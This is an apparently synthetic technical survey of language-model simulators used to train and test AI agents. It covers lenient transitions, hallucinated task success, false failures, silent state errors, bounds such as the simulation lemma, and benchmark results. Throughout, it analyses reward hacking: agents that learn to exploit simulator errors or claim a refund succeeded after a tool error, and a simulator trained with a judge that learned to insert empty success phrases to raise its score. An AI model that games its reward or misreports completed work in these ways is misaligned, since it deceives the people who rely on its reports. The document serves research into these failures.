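# Lenient transitions and hallucinated success in environments simulated by language models

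## What a language-model simulator does, and four ways it can be too lenient

A language-model simulator is a large language model that stands in for a website, an app, a software tool or a game. It receives the history of an interaction and the next command, and writes the text that the real system would have returned. Developers use these simulators to train or test AI agents when the real system is unavailable or too risky to use. Many papers call such a simulator a world model.

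Real systems reject many commands, for example because a file does not exist or a password has expired. A simulator that lets such commands succeed is too lenient, and an agent that practises on it can learn habits that fail on the real system. Simulators also reject commands that would work on the real system.

### Agents, environments and training

An agent is a program, usually a language model with some code around it, that acts on something outside the conversation. Its actions are commands, clicks or tool calls. A tool is a function that another program provides, such as "refund order", which takes an order number as input. The environment is whatever receives these actions. Its state is all the facts that determine how it will respond, such as which orders exist and which ones the shop has already refunded. After an action, the environment updates its state and returns an observation,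 the text that the agent sees. Each such step is called a transition.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write the transition as a draw from a probability distribution, P(s′, o | s, a), where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and o the observation. The agent sees only o, which can omit much of s′. For example, deleting a file in a terminal usually prints nothing, but a later attempt to read that file has to fail.

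The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has seen into its next action. In a language-model agent, the policy is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There are two main ways to train them. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reproduce the actions in recorded runs. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own runs, a judge or a program gives each run a numerical reward, and training makes the actions from high-reward runs more likely.

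A simulator replaces P with a language model. In the simplest design, the model gets a description of the environment, the history so far and the new action, and predicts the next observation. This design doesn't store the state, so the model has to reconstruct it from the transcript at every step. Other designs give the model more information or instructions. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026), a set of 400 test calls, provides the full record from before the call and the tool's source code, and requires the model to return both the message and a list of changes to the record. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) has the model check that the action is available, check its preconditions, work out the result, update the state and reply, in that order.

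### Why developers simulate

Hand-built environments take a lot of work because each one needs its own tools, interfaces and reward function, as Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*. They use a language model in place of all three. For supervised fine-tuning, their model writes whole runs at once, including the user's messages and the tool results. For reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o4-mini answers the agent turn by turn.

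Some environments are very hard to simulate in ordinary code. In *Memphis*, Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol direct two human workers in Cairo over chat to build as many desk lamps as possible, then turned the first two of the five shifts into a simulation. They first wrote the simulator as ordinary code. Every round of checks turned up another corner case, such as a worker who kept searching a district after the agent had told him to stop, and the fixes sometimes broke something else. So they had one language model simulate the workers, the shops and the city, and kept about 2,000 lines of Python for jobs such as tracking the clock and the budget.

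There are also systems that nobody can practise on. *Qwen-AgentWorld*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), lists irreversible operations, proprietary deployments and software with no public implementation. It also cites control as an advantage, since a simulator can be told to return partial results, which forces the agent to take extra steps.

Simulating an environment with a language model can cost more than running the real one. Long and colleagues report that a plainly prompted terminal simulator costs roughly 4 cents and takes 26 seconds per observation, while their own more careful simulator costs about 19 cents and takes 38 seconds. A real terminal runs most commands almost instantly and nearly for free. The savings come from not having to build or obtain the environment, and the Qwen Team says explicitly that cutting costs is not its motive.

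### A refund that should fail

Refunds are a natural candidate for simulation because no shop wants an agent to practise on live accounts. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on a kettle that arrived 41 days ago, and the shop gives refunds for 30 days. Her order number is 48213, but the agent swaps two digits and calls the refund tool with 48231, which belongs to no order. The real tool returns an error. A competent agent then looks up the customer's orders, finds the right number and tries again, but the tool refuses because the refund window has closed. The agent should then explain this to the customer or pass the case to a member of staff, without issuing a refund.

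A lenient simulator can go wrong here in four ways.

**It accepts the invalid call.** The agent sends 48231 and reads that the refund has gone through. Long and colleagues show the same error in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. When the agent typed a "put" command that the game does not support, a plainly prompted simulator reported that the object was now in place, whereas the real game does nothing. Ahmed and Khalil, who write that a language model "tends to make the world too easy", saw a physical version of this error. In an early simulation, an agent hit its target by taping light strips inside card tubes, a design it had never tested but which worked every time.

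Telling the simulator to check each call first catches only some errors. The simulator prompt in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) requires an error message if the call is malformed, names a tool that does not exist or lacks a required parameter. The call with 48231 passes these checks because its only error is the number, which has to be checked against the shop's orders. *SynthTools* (2025) goes further by comparing the parameters with background data before generating a response, which would catch the wrong number if the data include the shop's orders.

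**It invents a confirmation.** The simulator returns "Refund RF-90817 confirmed, $39 to your card", and the agent can quote RF-90817 to the customer or pass it to another tool. This can happen under the prompt that Li and colleagues use for customer-service tasks. The simulator should use a matching result from the example conversation if there is one, and otherwise "generate reasonable results" from the query. In one of their illustrations, the simulator fills in a traveller's profile this way, including a date of birth and a card identifier. That does little harm if the customer exists, but the same instruction can yield a refund for an order that doesn't exist.

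**It skips a state that blocks the action.** Now the agent has the right number, 48213. The order is real and the customer is the right one, but the call is still invalid because the order was delivered more than 30 days ago. The simulator may lack the delivery date, or have it and fail to apply the 30-day rule, and in either case it never returns "refund window closed". Ahmed and Khalil found milder forms of this. When they let the model decide the simulated workers' mistakes, it produced nine, all late reports or detours of a few minutes, so they had a separate program draw the mistakes at random. They also found an omission in the facts they had supplied. Technicians in Cairo missed a promised time in three of five cases, but the simulated technicians who did the wiring kept all 20 of their promises, because the only technician the file described as ever late was across the city. Each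 simulated technician behaved as the file prescribed, so a check against the file could not reveal the problem.

**It declares the task complete.** This can happen even when every tool result is right. For example, a tool correctly returns an error, but the agent writes "I have refunded your kettle", and the simulator, now playing the customer, thanks the agent and ends the conversation. Li and colleagues' simulator writes both the customer's messages and the tool results, and it ends the conversation once the task counts as done.

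Accepting the call, inventing the confirmation and skipping the closed window are lenient transitions, which are errors in a single step. Declaring the task complete is a hallucinated success, an error about the whole task. A lenient transition often leads to a hallucinated success because the simulator's later outputs stay consistent with the mistake. In the ALFWorld case, later observations agreed with the false placement and the run ended in success, but the task failed when the researchers replayed the same commands in the real game. In the shop, a later query about the order would likewise return "refunded", and the agent would have no sign of the error.

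### Errors of other kinds

False failure is the reverse of leniency. Suppose the order number is right, the kettle arrived last week, and the simulator wrongly reports that the shop has already refunded the order. Liu and colleagues document a similar case, in which a call adds three wildlife sightings to a database. The real tool accepts all three. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates entered within a minute of one another, although their timestamps were more than eleven days apart, and three other models rejected ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. The tool's code contained no such rules. One simulator can also err in both directions. In *Memphis* the technicians were too punctual, while all 44 of the longer car rides ran late, compared with four of six in Cairo.

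In a silent state error, the simulator returns a correct message but keeps an incorrect record. For example, it may rightly confirm a legitimate refund but still list the order as unrefunded, so a second request would pay out again. One test call in *EnvSimBench*, which verifies a one-time password, should change five fields of the record. Six of the seven models returned exactly the right message, but none produced the right record. One model identified all five fields, and its only error was a clock reading that was off by 34 seconds, which it had no way of knowing. The other six also got at least one field wrong that had nothing to do with the clock.

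Differences in wording are mostly harmless. For example, where a real tool returned a structured record with a failure flag and the text "Security not found", Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned only the text. A strict string comparison counts that as an error, even though both responses report the same failure. But not every mismatch from that model is just formatting. For another call that the real tool rejected, it returned "Workout scheduled successfully". It correctly left the record unchanged, so only the message was too lenient, but the message is the part the agent sees.

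### Two rates, and why accuracy hides them

Two ratios capture leniency, one for single steps and one for whole tasks.

False-acceptance rate = invalid actions that the simulator accepts ÷ all invalid actions

False-success share = simulated successes that fail when someone runs the same actions for real ÷ all simulated successes

An invalid action is one that the real environment would reject. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the false-acceptance rate, because most calls in a typical record are valid. Suppose we compare two simulators on 1,000 calls, of which 950 are valid and 50 are invalid.

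| | Valid, accepted | Valid, rejected | Invalid, accepted | Invalid, rejected | Accuracy | False-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 950 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Rejects too much | 900 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 95% | 0% |

The first simulator could be a single line of code that always prints "success", and it would still score 95%. The second is equally accurate but has the opposite fault, rejecting about one valid call in nineteen. In *EnvSimBench*, 20 of the 400 calls fail in the real environment, which is also one in twenty. A sample of 20 failing calls gives only a rough estimate of any false-acceptance rate.

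The false-success share depends on how the invalid calls are spread across tasks, so it can't be calculated from the false-acceptance rate alone. Suppose the 1,000 calls make up 100 tasks of ten calls each, and the simulator that accepts everything reports 100 successes. If the 50 invalid calls fall in 50 different tasks, and each was a necessary step, half of the reported successes are false. If they all fall in five tasks, the share is only 5%.

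Some papers report a related measure, the consistency ratio, which Long and colleagues take from *From Word to World* (2025). It is the success rate of simulated runs when replayed in the real environment, divided by the agent's success rate when it works directly in that environment. A ratio of one can coexist with many false successes. For example, an agent might solve 80 of 100 tasks directly and all 100 in the simulator, with 80 of the simulated runs still succeeding on replay. The consistency ratio is then one, but the false-success share is 20%.

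### Leniency in the judge

In reinforcement learning, a language model often also judges the agent's work and assigns the reward, so the judge can be too lenient as well as the simulator. In the refund case, the simulator may invent a confirmation, and even a careful judge reading the transcript will then give full marks. Or the simulator may correctly return an error, but the agent may claim success anyway and a careless judge may believe it. A stricter judge fixes only the second problem, because the transcript is its only evidence.

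Li and colleagues use o4-mini both to simulate the environment and to judge the agent. Their judging prompt for office tasks warns against accepting the agent's claim that it has finished, which guards only against the careless verdict. *Democratizing Tool Learning* combines the two jobs further by having the model give the tool result and a reward of −1, 0 or 1 in a single answer. If the model has no record that order 48231 is missing, both will probably be wrong.

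Other designs separate the jobs. *Implicit Intelligence* hides the scoring rubric from the simulator. Ahmed and Khalil use a separate instance of GPT-6.1 Sol as judge, with a rule that a lamp with uncertain wiring does not count. A different model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audits each run for errors that helped or hurt the agent. Separate instances of one model can still miss the same errors, so the audit by a different model is the stronger safeguard.

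Training a simulator on a judge's scores can also make it lenient. The Qwen Team trained its simulator by reinforcement learning, with a language model scoring each predicted observation. The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its score without making the prediction more faithful. An agent processing a refund would read such a phrase as confirmation. The team's countermeasures included a program that checks some predictions against fixed rules and supplies a tenth of the reward.

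## Theory: how a lenient simulator changes which behaviour looks best

The Qwen Team's simulator learned to add phrases about success because they raised its score. An agent that trains inside a simulator is similarly trained to raise its reward. That reward depends on the simulated outcome, so training also strengthens actions that succeed only because the simulator is wrong about them. This is called simulator exploitation or, in many papers, model exploitation.

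### Why training finds the lenient spots

Training favours lenient errors even when the simulator is harsh just as often. Suppose ten policies each succeed in half of all real runs, and the simulator independently rates each at either 60% or 40%, with equal odds. Its ratings are right on average, but a developer who picks the highest-rated policy will almost certainly get an overrated one, because the chance that all ten are rated 40% is one in 1,024.

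False failures instead train the agent away from behaviour that would have worked. Once the agent stops trying that behaviour, it cannot discover in later runs that the simulator was wrong to reject it.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from recorded data, describes how optimisation can push a policy towards states and actions unlike those in the data, where the learned model predicts higher returns than the real environment would give. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls it "hallucinating value" when a planner assigns a high value to action sequences that would never succeed in reality.

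*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) describes an example from a text game simulated by a language model. The agent tried dancing in a closet, and the simulator replied "You can't dance here" but raised the score by ten points in the same reply. In its next message, the agent concluded that "amusing" actions earn points. No training took place between the two messages, but reinforcement learning on that run would have rewarded the dance.

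High average accuracy gives little protection against a policy that exploits a simulator's errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on a single crucial transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. The average also depends on which agent is acting. The simulator that accepts everything scored 95% because only 5% of the calls were invalid. If training in it teaches the agent to make invalid calls 40% of the time, the simulator's accuracy falls to 60%, although the simulator has not changed.

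Dann and colleagues therefore ask whether every policy of interest has nearly the same value, or expected total reward, in the simulator as in reality. A simulator can meet this standard even if it ignores the static on a background television, because the static doesn't affect reward. Matching only the value of the best policy is not enough, because two environments can have the same highest value but entirely different policies that achieve it.

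### How errors add up over a run

Suppose a simulator gets each transition wrong with probability 2%, independently of the other steps. The chance of at least one error in t steps is then 1 − 0.98^t, which is 18% for 10 steps, 45% for 30 steps and 87% for 100 steps.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) applies this formula to a language model that predicts small simulated worlds one step at a time. None of the model's 24 twenty-step runs matched the true sequence exactly, while verified programs for the same worlds got all 24 right. The model's first error came on average at about step 1.4 in one world and about step 11 in another, so an error rate measured in one environment does not reliably predict the rate in another.

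The 45% figure assumes that errors at different steps are independent. With an average error rate of 2% per step, the share of 30-step runs containing an error could be as low as 2%, if the same runs go wrong at every step, or as high as 60%, if no run goes wrong twice. Lenient errors probably cluster, because a simulator that has accepted a wrong order number tends to stay consistent with it. Fewer than 45% of runs would then be affected, but each would contain more errors.

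Many errors also don't affect the outcome. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) uses the independence formula to calculate a 97.8% chance that one planning agent makes an error within ten steps. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini on live planning tasks, an agent working alone had a hallucinated-state rate of 17.6% and still completed every task.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a 2002 result by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh, turns a limit on the error of each step into a limit on the error in a policy's value. It uses a discount factor γ, slightly below one, which multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t. The effective horizon, h = 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. If the simulator gets the rewards right, the lemma as Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it comes to

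|V − V̂| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)² = δh(h − 1)

Here V is the policy's real value and V̂ is its simulated value. The total variation distance δ is the largest amount of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. The lemma assumes that the same policy runs in both environments, that both have the same states and actions, and that each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. Because δ is a maximum, a low average error does not guarantee that δ is small.

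With δ = 0.02 and h = 30, the value can be off by 17.4 out of a maximum of 30. With h = 100 the formula gives 198, which is useless because the value cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr trace this to the older proof, which lets the simulator misplace another 2% of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. They track the overlap between the simulated and real state distributions instead, and show that at least (1 − δ)^t of it survives after t steps. Their bound is

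|V − V̂| ≤ h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

This gives 11 out of 30, or 66 out of 100. No tighter bound is possible under these assumptions, because some pairs of environments reach it exactly. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 per step while its account is open, and the real account has a 2% chance per step of locking for good. The agent's value is 30 in a simulator where accounts never lock, but 19 in the real environment.

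Many agent tasks give a single reward at the end. For these tasks, the overlap after 30 steps is at least 0.98^30, or 55%, so the simulated success rate can exceed the real one by at most 45 percentage points. The compounding calculation gives the same number, but this bound doesn't assume that steps are independent, because the 2% limit holds at every state.

The guarantee is weaker for a policy trained in the simulator. Its real value can fall short of the best real policy's by up to twice the bound, since the simulator may underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the trained policy's. With h = 30, the shortfall can be as large as 22 out of 30.

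A lenient simulator can have a large δ because of a single wrong transition. The real refund tool always rejects order 48231. A simulator that always accepts it puts all the probability on a wrong next state, so δ = 1, however accurate the simulator is elsewhere. The bound is then h − 1, which rules out almost nothing.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the model's average error on the states that the data-collecting policy visits, and adds a term for how far the trained policy has moved from the data-collecting one. This bound also grows with the square of the effective horizon. The paper then derives a version for short simulated runs that start from real states. Taken literally, that version implies that it is best not to use the model at all.

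### A careful policy and a careless one

These bounds limit how wrong a score can be, but training depends on which policy scores higher. For example, two agents might handle refunds, with each success worth 1. The careful agent looks up the order before it calls the refund tool. It succeeds 80% of the time but loses 0.1 for the lookup, perhaps as a penalty for the extra step. The careless agent skips the lookup and succeeds 30% of the time. Their real values are 0.7 and 0.3.

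If the simulator turns a share f of real failures into successes, a policy with a real success rate p succeeds in the simulator at a rate of p + f(1 − p). The careful policy scores 0.7 + 0.2f and the careless one 0.3 + 0.7f, so the careful policy leads by 0.5(1 − f) − 0.1.

| f | Careful policy's score | Careless policy's score | Careful policy's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
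| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The lead from checking turns negative when f exceeds 0.8. Raising f helps the careless policy more because it has more failures that the simulator can count as successes. At f = 0.5 the policies are still ranked correctly, but the lead is less than half its real size, so training has a weaker signal to learn from.

The value of f at which the ranking flips depends on the penalty for checking. With a penalty of 0.25, the ranking flips once f exceeds 0.5, and with a penalty of 0.02, it flips only once f exceeds 0.96. With no penalty, the lead of the behaviour that checks shrinks towards zero as f rises but never turns negative.

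That assumes the same f for both policies, but f is probably higher for careless mistakes. The careful agent's remaining failures may come from a closed refund window, which the simulator can catch if it has the rule. The careless agent's failures come from unchecked inputs, such as a wrong order number, which a simulator can't detect without the list of orders. If the simulator forgives none of the careful policy's failures, the careless policy scores higher when the simulator forgives more than 57% of the careless policy's failures. If it forgives 20% of the careful policy's failures, the threshold is 63%. With separate rates, the careless policy can score higher even when checking carries no penalty. The threshold is then 71% if the simulator forgives none of the careful policy's failures.

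*From Word to World* provides some indirect evidence for this. Simulated runs by weaker agents such as GPT-4o-mini often had consistency ratios below 70%, because their actions drifted away from the simulator's training data. But the ratio reflects errors of every kind, so it gives no estimate of f.

False failures can also make the careless policy look better. If the simulator rejects a share g of real successes, the same for both policies, the careful policy's lead becomes 0.5(1 − f − g) − 0.1, which is negative when f + g exceeds 0.8. The careful policy also makes an extra call that the simulator might wrongly reject. If false failures come only from that call, and each one makes the run fail, the careless policy looks better once the careful policy loses more than half of its successes this way.

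### When a reversal must exist

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, defines a simulator as exploitable if one policy earns strictly more than another in reality but strictly less in the simulator. The careful and careless policies are such a pair at f = 0.9. Only the order of the policies matters, so a simulator can greatly overrate every policy without being exploitable.

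The researchers then ask which sets of policies can avoid reversals. They set aside simulators that give every policy the same score and those that put every policy in the right order, ties included. Among non-stationary policies, whose rule can change from step to step, every remaining simulator is exploitable.

The proof uses blends of policies. A blend acts like an agent that tosses a weighted coin before the run to choose which of two policies to follow, so its value is the weighted average of theirs. Suppose policy A beats policy B in reality but ties with it in the simulator, and policy C beats policy D in the simulator. The proof blends a small proportion of D into A and the same proportion of C into B. If that proportion is small enough, the first blend still has the higher value in reality, but the second has the higher value in the simulator.

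The researchers needed a different proof for stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step. It covers any set of policies that contains an open region, where every small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. If some small change raises the real value and lowers the simulated one, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere in the region, the simulator must order all the policies correctly, a case the researchers have already excluded. The result also holds for the set of all near-optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones, so limiting the agent to good policies doesn't remove the reversals.

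A developer who uses a simulator to choose among ten saved versions of an agent has a finite set of policies, and reversals are not inevitable there, as the careful and careless policies show at f = 0.5. For reward functions, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) showed in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that a finite set of policies always has an informative but imperfect reward that causes no reversals. The 2026 paper adds a mild condition to that theorem and shows that the theorem doesn't carry over to simulators. Its counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns the full reward at every step, another earns nothing, and the third always falls in between. Every possible simulator orders these three correctly, so nothing is exploitable, but none produces a different ordering that is still safe. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee such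 a simulator.

### The safe horizon

Some reversals are too small to matter, so the relaxed definition counts a pair of policies as ε-exploitable only if the real gap and the simulated gap are both larger than a tolerance ε. At f = 0.9 the real gap is 0.40 and the simulated gap is 0.05, so the careful and careless policies are ε-exploitable only if ε is below 0.05. The definition can understate the harm, because an agent that switches to the careless policy still loses 0.40 in reality.

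Theorem 2 of the paper gives a horizon within which no pair is ε-exploitable. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, and δ is the largest total variation distance at any state and action. The guarantee holds whenever 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's bound on the simulator's error in estimating a policy's value. H is the horizon at which this bound reaches ε. Up to H, the simulator misjudges every policy's value by at most ε. If it ranks two policies in the wrong order, the real and simulated gaps between their values add up to at most 2ε and cannot both exceed ε. An agent that follows the simulator's ranking can therefore lose at most 2ε in reality.

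With δ = 0.02 and a tolerance of one step's maximum reward, the safe horizon is about 8 steps. A horizon of 30 steps would need δ of about 0.0012. If the simulator always accepts a call that the real tool always rejects, δ = 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + ε. The paper also gives a rougher rule that a horizon below √(ε/δ) is safe.

The safe horizon H cannot be extended in general, because the researchers constructed a pair of environments that becomes exploitable just beyond it. Typical cases can be much milder. They compared a three-state environment with several alternatives at γ = 0.9, where the largest possible value is 10. The largest reversal was 4.35 for an alternative with δ = 0.64 and only 0.66 for one with δ = 0.81, although the theorem's bound was above 8.5 for both. A third alternative, made by mixing 30% uniform randomness into every transition, had δ = 0.14 and no reversal. The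 mixing weakened the effect of the actions but kept the policies in the same order.

### Whether training reaches a reversal

The theorems guarantee that a reversed pair of policies exists, but the two may be almost identical, because the proof for stationary policies takes an arbitrarily small step. Training may also never reach the pair. For example, an agent that always checks the order never gets a reward for skipping the check.

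The closest large experiment, in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023), tested wrong rewards rather than wrong transitions. It optimised imperfect rewards in small artificial environments and produced 30,400 data points. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation increased. The rewards and environments were mostly random, so the percentage doesn't carry over to language agents, but the experiment does show that such drops can be common without happening every time.

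A simulator can also make large errors in its scores and still rank policies correctly. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's gap as its simulated score minus its real score. If every policy has the same gap, the ranking stays the same. Two policies swap places only when the worse policy's gap exceeds the better one's by more than the better one's real lead. At f = 0.9, the careless policy's gap is 0.63 and the careful policy's is 0.18. The difference of 0.45 is slightly more than the careful policy's real lead of 0.40, so the simulator ranks the careless policy higher.

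*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a stricter definition of reward hacking, under which the optimised policy must do worse in reality than the policy it started from. A refund agent that starts out careful and becomes careless meets this definition, because its real value drops from 0.7 to 0.3. An agent that starts at 0.2 and ends up with the same careless policy does not, although training has missed a much better policy. Training in a lenient simulator can therefore improve an agent's real performance and still teach it a bad habit.

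Some experiments with learned models of physical movement found little exploitation. Janner and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot on short predicted runs that branched off from real states. Predicted and real returns were highly correlated, and across their tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also reports small differences on a swing-up task, which it attributes to the short prediction horizon and possibly to replanning at every step. Both methods return to real states often. A language-model simulator that plays out a whole task from the first message doesn't, so its errors have longer to build up.

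*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that a reliable short rollout doesn't establish safety over a long horizon, because some consequences appear only after the rollout ends. For example, if the simulation ends when the customer thanks the agent, a duplicate refund that the shop finds a month later never affects the reward.

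## Single-step tests against executable environments

The theoretical bounds depend on δ, the simulator's largest error on any single transition. Researchers can't check every state and action, but they can run a sample of actions in a real program, give the same actions to a simulator and count the differences. These single-step tests give the simulator the correct state before each action, so one wrong prediction can't affect the next. They can measure leniency only if the sample includes actions that the real program refuses, and most tests include few such actions or don't score them separately.

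### How EnvSimBench scores a call

Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini as an agent for up to 30 steps in each of 191 small programs, such as a fund-management system and a login service. The programs came from EnvScaler, which automatically generates executable tool environments. For every call, the researchers recorded the program's reply and its full state before and after. Of the 400 calls they then chose from 167 of the programs, 20 fail, 80 succeed without changing the state, and 300 change between 1 and 12 of its fields.

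The simulator receives the starting state and the tool's code but not the earlier conversation. The benchmark scores its message and its list of changes separately. Feedback Match is the share of messages that match the real ones character for character. For Config Match, a program applies the predicted changes to the starting state and compares the result with the real state after the call. One wrong field makes the whole answer wrong. The real programs supply all the correct answers, so no language model acts as judge.

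The table shows part of the results for seven models with extended reasoning turned off. "Message" stands for Feedback Match and "state" for Config Match.

| Model | 20 failing calls: message | 20 failing calls: state | One field changes: state | Five fields change: message | Five fields change: state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 100% | 36% | 74% | 4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 90% | 100% | 64% | 60% | 2% |
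| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 100% | 60% | 74% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95% | 100% | 68% | 80% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15% | 100% | 56% | 22% | 0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 80% | 100% | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 64% | 90% | 2% |

### Calls that should fail

Every model left the state unchanged on all 20 failing calls. When given the tool's code and the current state, the models mostly avoided changes that an invalid call should not cause.

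This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a failing call changes nothing, so an empty list of changes earns full marks. Many of the models also predict no change when a call should change five or more fields. A program that always predicted no change would score 100% on the failing calls and 25% on the whole benchmark, compared with 32.5% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 42.3% for the best of the seven models. One version of a small simulator that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned got 96% of the states right on the failing and no-change calls but none of the messages.

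The error message is a better sign that a simulator has recognised a failure. Six of the seven models exactly reproduced 16 to 19 of the 20 error messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only three, mostly because it returned bare text. With extended reasoning, its score on state-changing calls rose from 12% to 61%, which also suggests that its low scores came largely from formatting.

A simulator's output can differ from the environment's even when both report a failure. For example, Sonnet 4.6 added the station and the date to a plain "No observations found". The number of mismatches is therefore only an upper limit on how many failing calls could have looked like successes to an agent. For six of the models, that limit is between one and four of the 20 failing calls. For Sonnet 4.6, between 1 and 17 calls could have looked like successes. The one clear case is a workout that it reported as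 scheduled.

Twenty calls are also too few to rule out a substantial false-acceptance rate. Even a perfect score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a simulator that wrongly accepts up to about 14% of calls that should fail. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence would take 299 such calls without a mistake. Testing seven models doesn't enlarge the sample, since they all answered the same 20 calls. Liu and colleagues also built a larger set of 1,300 calls, with 100 for each number of changed fields from 0 to 12, but among the calls that change nothing, they don't separate those that fail from those that only read data. GPT-5.4 predicted a wrong state for two calls in that group, and either could have been a lenient transition or a mistake on a valid call.

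The conditions were also unusually easy because the simulator had the tool's code and complete state, and a developer who has both can usually run the tool instead. The published examples of failing calls involve a security that isn't in the database, a station without observations and a missing choice between two arguments, all of which a careful reader of the code and state could catch. These calls came from GPT-4o-mini, and an agent in training may start making different kinds of invalid calls.

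### Correct messages with wrong records

Accuracy on the state falls steeply as calls change more fields. The models got 36–72% of the states right when one field changed and 0–4% when five did. On the larger set, accuracy fell from 53–81% to 1–6%. Extended reasoning made little difference. Over all state-changing calls in the original benchmark, accuracy on the state was 19–25% with it and 10–23% without it.

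Liu and colleagues call this the state-change cliff, although the decline isn't steady. Some models do better at seven fields than at five because many of the larger calls repeat one simple change. For example, six models correctly handled a call that blocks ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar. Calls that change several unrelated fields are much harder.

Strict scoring accounts for part of the collapse. Among the wrong states on calls that change three or more fields, 23–28% involve a value that can't be predicted without running the code, such as a clock reading or an automatically generated identifier. Missed side effects account for some of the other errors. When a call should have created a new entry, 68–79% of the failed predictions left it out. For example, the tool for returning a piece of equipment updates four fields and adds a log entry. DeepSeek-V3.2 updated three of the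 fields and omitted the log entry. Four other models wrote a plausible status for returned equipment that appeared nowhere in the code.

The agent often has no way to notice that a simulated state is wrong, because the message it receives is correct. For DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Liu and colleagues report that 50–64% of the wrong states on calls changing three or more fields came with exactly the right message. Their score tables imply a higher share for two of these models. GLM-5 got 208 of the 250 states wrong but only 52 of the messages, so at least 156 of the wrong states, or 75%, had a correct message. The same calculation gives at least 69% for GPT-5.4. In the larger set, DeepSeek-V3.2 got every message right and every state wrong on the 100 calls that change three fields.

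These are silent state errors rather than lenient transitions, because the call is valid and both the real tool and the simulator accept it. They can cause false successes or false failures later. In the one-time-password call, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed to record the attempt. If the login service locks an account after too many attempts, the simulated account might never lock, and an agent that guesses codes could succeed in simulation but fail against the real service. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini and GLM-5 recorded the attempt but didn't set the "verified" flag. If a later tool checks that flag, the simulator would reject a user who had logged in properly.

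EnvSimBench doesn't measure how often either happens, because it never feeds a predicted state into another call. Simulators that keep an explicit record are the most directly affected. A simulator that works only from the transcript has no such record to corrupt, but it has to infer the verified flag and the number of attempts from messages that may mention neither.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 may be safer simulators despite their low message scores, because their errors are more likely to appear as mismatches that a monitoring program can catch. This seems doubtful, because Sonnet 4.6 produced 17 mismatched messages but 20 correct states on the failing calls, so most alarms based on mismatches would have been false. The monitoring program would also need the real reply for comparison, which a simulator is normally meant to replace.

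### Valid calls that the simulators rejected

The benchmark also contains false failures, in which a model rejects a call that the real tool accepts. One such call marks a task as completed when the state in the prompt lists it as "in progress". DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused because of an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 replied that it couldn't find the task. As with the rejected wildlife sightings, the models seem to have applied rules common in such software instead of the rules in the code.

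These cases show that leniency isn't a general tendency of the models, even when they have the code, but Liu and colleagues don't give a rate for false failures either. The message scores again set an upper limit, because a model that reproduces a success message exactly hasn't rejected the call. On the 25 calls that change one field, Gemini matched every message, so it rejected none. GLM-5 rejected at most one and DeepSeek-V3.2 at most five, or 20%. On the 50 calls that change five fields, DeepSeek-V3.2 missed 13 messages, so its limit rises to 26%.

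A rejection also usually comes with an empty list of changes. On a valid call, Config Match therefore counts a false failure and a forgotten update as the same error, and only the message shows which one occurred.

### Tools without their source code

Simulators usually have less information to work from. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator in which an agent can rehearse tool calls before making the real ones. The simulator has each tool's written description and its schema, which lists the inputs and their types, but not its code. Ordinary rules first check that the tool exists and that the inputs have the right type. A language model then looks for errors that the schema doesn't cover, such as a company name where the description requires a stock ticker.

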